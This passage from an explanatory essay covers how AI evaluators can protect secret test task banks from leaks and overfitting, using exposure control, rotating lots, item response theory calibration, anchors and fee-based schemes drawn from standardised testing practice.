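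The small number of people needed is not surprising. If each candidate sees a fifth of a pool and remembers a third of that, 20 candidates acting independently would together recall about 75% of the pool.

ETS had been slow to rotate its question pools. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, by a group critical of standardised testing, cites court papers showing that ETS used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months. Two ETS test developers had warned a year before the launch that candidates might memorise parts of the pool and combine them. After the Kaplan affair, ETS promised more pools and hundreds of additional questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). ETS also sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 in a settlement and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero,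 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

More pools did not end the problem. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that ETS later found current questions on websites in China and Korea. ETS had compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea.

### Limiting how often each question appears

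An adaptive exam wears out its best questions first, because the program keeps choosing the ones that reveal most about a candidate. In 1985 Sympson and Hetter proposed a way to prevent this, which the US armed forces adopted for their computerised entrance test. It works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a ceiling on how many candidates may see any one question. For important exams, 20% is common.
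2. A computer simulates thousands of candidates taking the exam and counts how often the program selects each question.
3. Any question above the ceiling gets an acceptance probability below 1. If the program selects a question for 50% of candidates, for example, the probability is 0.4, because $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.
4. The computer repeats the simulation, since turning away popular questions makes the program select others more often. It adjusts the probabilities until the highest exposure settles near the ceiling.
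5. In the real exam, the program selects the best question for the candidate and then draws a random number to decide whether to use it. If not, it moves on to the next best.

*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that the method limits how often popular questions are used but may do little to increase the use of neglected ones. An organiser can therefore still end up paying for questions that hardly anyone sees.

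*S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version for the Duolingo English Test that draws each question at random, favoring informative questions and making overused ones less likely to appear. In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target of 1%, the most exposed question appeared in at most 1.24% of sessions.

Sharpnack and colleagues also track exposure among candidates of similar ability, because a question that is rare overall may still reach most of the strongest candidates. This would be a serious problem in AI testing because the leading models are close in ability, so an adaptive test would give nearly all of them the same hard tasks.

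Exposure limits help less against a provider that keeps its logs. If each test draws a random fifth of the bank, those logs would hold 93% of the tasks after 12 tests. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the effective bank size: the number of independent test sessions an organiser can put together before any content repeats. A bank of 600 tasks, with 120 in each test, has an effective size of five.

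### Different lots for different developers

Exam organisers also divide their questions into several pools and rotate the pools among testing sites. In *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2002) did this with 2,131 questions from the American law school admission test. Their program groups questions that are similar in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. It then assigns the questions in each group to different pools, so that the pools are similar. Pools can also overlap, with often-used questions in few pools and rarely used ones in many.

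Several item pools protect better than one against candidates who share questions, but only under certain conditions, which Zhang and Chang (2005) work out in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*.

An AI evaluator could give each developer its own lot instead of opening the lots one after another. Suppose five developers each submit six models over the two and a half years. Under the original schedule, every developer's servers might receive all 600 tasks. With one lot per developer, each receives only 120, and if a task becomes public, the evaluator knows which developer to investigate first.

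The drawback of separate lots is that each developer gets six scores on the same 120 tasks. If it picks the best of six equally good, independent models, luck inflates the winner's score by about 5.8 points. With lots that change every six months, a developer gets only one or two scores per lot, so it has few scores to choose from. Separate lots are therefore better if the main worry is leaks, and successive lots if it is overfitting to scores.

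### Putting different lots on one scale

Under either arrangement, models take different tests. Suppose two models each solve about half of all tasks, and are both right or both wrong on 85% of them. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.5 points if they take the same lot, but 6.5 points if they take different lots, because one lot may happen to be harder.

Exam organisers correct for this with *item response theory*, a family of models that describe how likely a given test taker is to solve a given question. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025), from the university's centre for research on foundation models, applies the simplest one, the Rasch model, to AI tests. It gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, and assumes that

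$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time.

Suppose a reference model solves 50% of lot 1 but only 42% of lot 2. If the tasks within each lot are treated as equally difficult, lot 2 is 0.32 logits harder on the Rasch scale. A new model that solves 60% of lot 2 should then solve about 67% of lot 1. Adding the 8-point difference gives nearly the same result, 68%. But for a model that solves 95% of lot 2, addition gives an impossible 103%, while the Rasch scale gives 96%.

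Exam organisers usually judge how hard each batch of tasks is by comparing it with *anchor tasks*, which they keep in successive versions of a test. If the same people find the new tasks harder than the anchors, the new tasks are probably harder than the old ones too.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, use anchors to add new datasets to a collection of AI tests without rerunning old models. Their formula allows for several kinds of ability:

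$$\Pr(\text{correct on task } i) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\theta} + d_i}}{1 + e^{\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\theta} + d_i}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ lists a model's abilities, $\mathbf{a}_i$ describes how strongly the task depends on each, and $d_i$ reflects how easy it is. The method has four steps:

1. The program estimates these values for the first dataset from the answers of many reference models.
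2. It groups similar tasks and keeps the most typical one from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, it estimates values for the new tasks but leaves those of the existing anchors unchanged. Estimating everything again would shift the scale, and old results would no longer be comparable.
4. A new model answers only the anchors, and the program predicts its score on the full collection.

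In tests on more than 400 models, the predictions from 100 anchors per dataset were off by 2 to 3 points on average. Much of that accuracy comes from the number of anchors. On one of the two collections, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one, compared with 0.91 for a plain average over 100 randomly chosen questions.

The method suits large public tests better than small secret ones. A hundred anchors would take up most of a 120-task lot. Habba and colleagues also needed about 100 reference models for reliable results on that collection, although 25 were enough on the other.

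### Why anchors are dangerous, and what can replace them

Anchors work only if they stay in use, so they become the most exposed tasks in the bank. If each of the five lots contained the same 20 anchors, those tasks would appear in all 30 tests and each other task in only six.

Leaking the anchors also does more damage than leaking any other 20 tasks. Suppose a new model would solve half of all the tasks without a leak, but solves 70% of the anchors because they leaked. If its score is the share of all 120 tasks it solves, the leak adds about 3 points. But if the evaluator uses this model's results to estimate how hard the 100 new tasks are, it will conclude that the model can solve 70% of tasks of ordinary difficulty and that the new ones are unusually hard, so the leak adds 20 points.

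This assumes that all the tasks measure the same ability. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, on the US military test, quotes the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who pointed out that when teachers cover certain questions with only one group of students, the test also measures which group a student was in. Likewise, anchors that have leaked to one developer also measure whether a model came from that developer.

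One remedy is to link the lots in a chain. Lots 1 and 2 share some anchors, lots 2 and 3 share others, and so on. No anchor then appears in more than 12 tests. But each link adds some error, and if the errors are independent, the comparison between lots 1 and 5 has twice the error of a single link.

Reference models are a better solution. Before it opens the first lot, the institute can download several open-weight models and run them on all 600 tasks on its own machines. This measures how hard each lot is without exposing any tasks or requiring the lots to share any. The institute can also use the results to build matching lots, as Ariel and colleagues did, by finding groups of five similar tasks and putting one task from each group in each lot.

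How well this works depends on how similar the models are. In the example above, comparing two models on different lots had a standard error of 6.5 points. If every pair of models agrees on 85% of the tasks, correcting with one reference model reduces this to 5.0 points, and correcting with ten reduces it to 3.7, which is almost as good as testing both models on the same lot. Ten models are enough because the institute only needs the average difficulty of each lot, whereas Habba and colleagues estimated several values for every task.

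The correction gets worse as the reference models age. If they solve 20% of the tasks and the newest models solve 90%, the same tasks are no longer difficult for both groups. The institute should therefore add a stronger open-weight model from time to time and run it on every lot, including the retired ones.

The same runs provide the reference results for calibrating other evaluators. A retired lot can still be used for this even after a leak, because the downloaded models don't change, but it becomes less useful once evaluators know the tasks and the expected scores.

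### Charging developers for new tasks

Rotation after six tests treats every developer alike, although one who tests a single finished model does much less damage than one who tunes against the scores. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, propose charging for each score and using the money to buy new data. Users who overfit pay far more than those who don't. Applied to an AI test, the system would work like this:

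1. The evaluator buys two equally large sets of tasks, $S$ and $T$, and chooses an accuracy $\tau$, such as 10 points.
2. For each submitted model, it computes the score on both sets. If the two differ by no more than $\tau/2$, it returns the score on $S$ with a little random noise.
3. The developer pays a low price. For the $i$-th score that the system has ever returned, this is the cost of $96/(\tau^2 i)$ new tasks, so it falls steadily.
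4. If the two scores differ by more than $\tau/2$, the evaluator returns nothing and retires both sets. The developer whose model caused this pays a high price, enough to buy two sets three times as large with the help of the money already collected.
5. The evaluator also retires the sets, without a high price, once they have answered a fixed maximum number of questions. It can publish the old sets and continue with new ones.

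The developer receives scores only from $S$. A model that overfits to those scores does well on $S$ but not on $T$, so comparing its results on the two sets reveals the overfitting. A developer who fixes its models in advance will almost never cause such a difference, so the number of tasks needed to provide $M$ scores grows only with $\log M$. That number grows roughly with $\sqrt{M}$ if the developer adapts its models to earlier scores.

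The evaluator doesn't need to know who is adapting or which accounts belong to the same company. A rich developer can buy as many scores as it likes, and they will all still be accurate.

The obstacle is the number of tasks the system needs. For an accuracy of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formulas require about 18,000 tasks to begin with. The first score requires as many as 9,600 more, the hundredth as many as 96, and the ten-thousandth about one. For 100 models fixed in advance, the total is about 68,000 tasks, compared with about 41,500 if each model had a separate lot. For 1,000 models, the system needs about 90,000 tasks, compared with 530,000 for separate lots. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are large and expect a tighter analysis to reduce them.

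A single unlucky or reckless submission can also lead to a very large bill. Woodworth and colleagues describe a variant based on Thresholdout that limits the price of any one score but raises the price of other scores.

Like differential privacy, the system gives no protection if the prompts themselves leak. A model trained on both $S$ and $T$ would do equally well on the two sets, so the evaluator would not notice the leak.

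A much simpler fee would capture part of the idea. In the 600-task schedule, six tests use up 120 tasks, or 20 per test. The institute could charge developers for those 20, and charge more for testing a second model from the same company on the same lot.

### What evaluators do now

ARC Prize relies on new versions of its benchmark, which it plans to release "on a roughly annual basis" as the older sets become more exposed. Releases have been less regular so far, with more than five years between the first and second versions and one year between the second and third. Introducing a new type of task, such as the games in the third version, deals with saturation as well as leaks, but it makes scores from different versions impossible to compare.

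LiveBench, a test of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, replaces questions within a single version. About a sixth of them change each month, so the whole test turns over in about half a year (*Position*, 2026). The organisers can sustain this pace because they draw on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. They wait a month before publishing new questions, which keeps about a sixth of the test private at any time (*LiveBench*, 2024). The rest is public, so the protection comes mainly from the questions being newer than most models' training data.

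Even LiveBench did not quite keep to that pace at first. Its first update added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and its second replaced 132, or about 13%. Other refreshed tests have fallen much further behind. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems so that evaluators can choose ones published after a model's training ended. As of July 2026, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, its latest release stopped at problems from April 2025. Training data running to the end of 2025 could include every problem in that release.

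MLCommons instead keeps a reserve of unused prompts, which supplied the AILuminate prompts for the August 2026 double-blind pilot. A reserve costs nothing to maintain while it is unused, and unlike a yearly release, it can replace a leaked set at once. But a reserve from two years ago may be too easy by the time the evaluator needs it.

### Do generated variants count as new tasks?

Writing a program that produces thousands of tasks takes less work than writing the tasks by hand. Truong and colleagues mention private tests that fill in templates or add random changes, so that every model gets questions nobody has seen before. The wording of these questions is new, but a developer may already have seen the underlying problems.

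In the CleanScore experiments, most of the benefit of a leak carried over to reworded tasks with the same numbers and answers, so those tasks should hardly count as new. Changing the numbers helps more because a model can't just repeat a leaked answer, though it may still apply the leaked method. If a task is hard only because it requires one clever idea, no variant of it counts as new once that idea has leaked.

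Variants also measure less than their number suggests. If a bank of $n$ tasks contains $m$ variants of each template, and results on two variants of the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of a score becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

If 600 tasks come from 60 templates and results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 5.5 points instead of 2.0. The 600 variants then give only as much precision as about 82 independent tasks, which is fewer than one lot in the schedule.

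An evaluator can test whether its generator produces new tasks by training a small open model on some of the variants. If the model improves much more on other variants of the same templates than on unrelated tasks of the same kind, the variants shouldn't count as new. For calibration, the evaluator also has to rerun the reference models on every set of variants, since small changes can alter the difficulty.

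Language models can also write tasks without templates. A talk on the Stanford work, *Reliable and Efficient*, proposes generating questions on demand to avoid the cost of a large question bank. But if the generator runs behind an outside API, the API provider has a copy of every task before the first test.

### Publishing retired tasks and paying for new ones

Publishing a lot once it is out of use lets outsiders look for wrong answers and check old scores, and it gives developers realistic practice material. It also puts developers on an equal footing if some of them may have kept copies. According to FairTest, New York State extended some of its disclosure rules to adaptive exams for people partly for a similar reason, to give all candidates equal access to old questions.

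An evaluator should still withhold some retired lots from publication. Tasks on hacking or dangerous biology may be harmful to publish. Anchors must stay secret while any later lot uses them, and tasks that share a template with unused ones must stay secret too. Publishing 120 good examples also shows developers how to write thousands more of the same kind. Waiting until the twin lot from the same batch has also retired would limit that effect.

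The supply of new tasks is the main limit on rotation. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* says that experts often need days or weeks to build a diverse question bank. A bank of long agent tasks would take longer, since a single task can take days to build. There is some evidence that expert work is worth the time. Akhtar and colleagues link expert curation to slower saturation, though the benchmarks they compared also differed in age.

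To test one model a month and retire each lot after six tests, the institute needs 240 new tasks a year. If an expert takes two days to write and check each task, that is 480 days of work, enough to occupy about two people full time. This comes to 40 days of work per test. Allowing 12 tests per lot would halve the work, but each lot would stay in use for a year, and a leak could spoil twice as many scores before the next lot replaced it.
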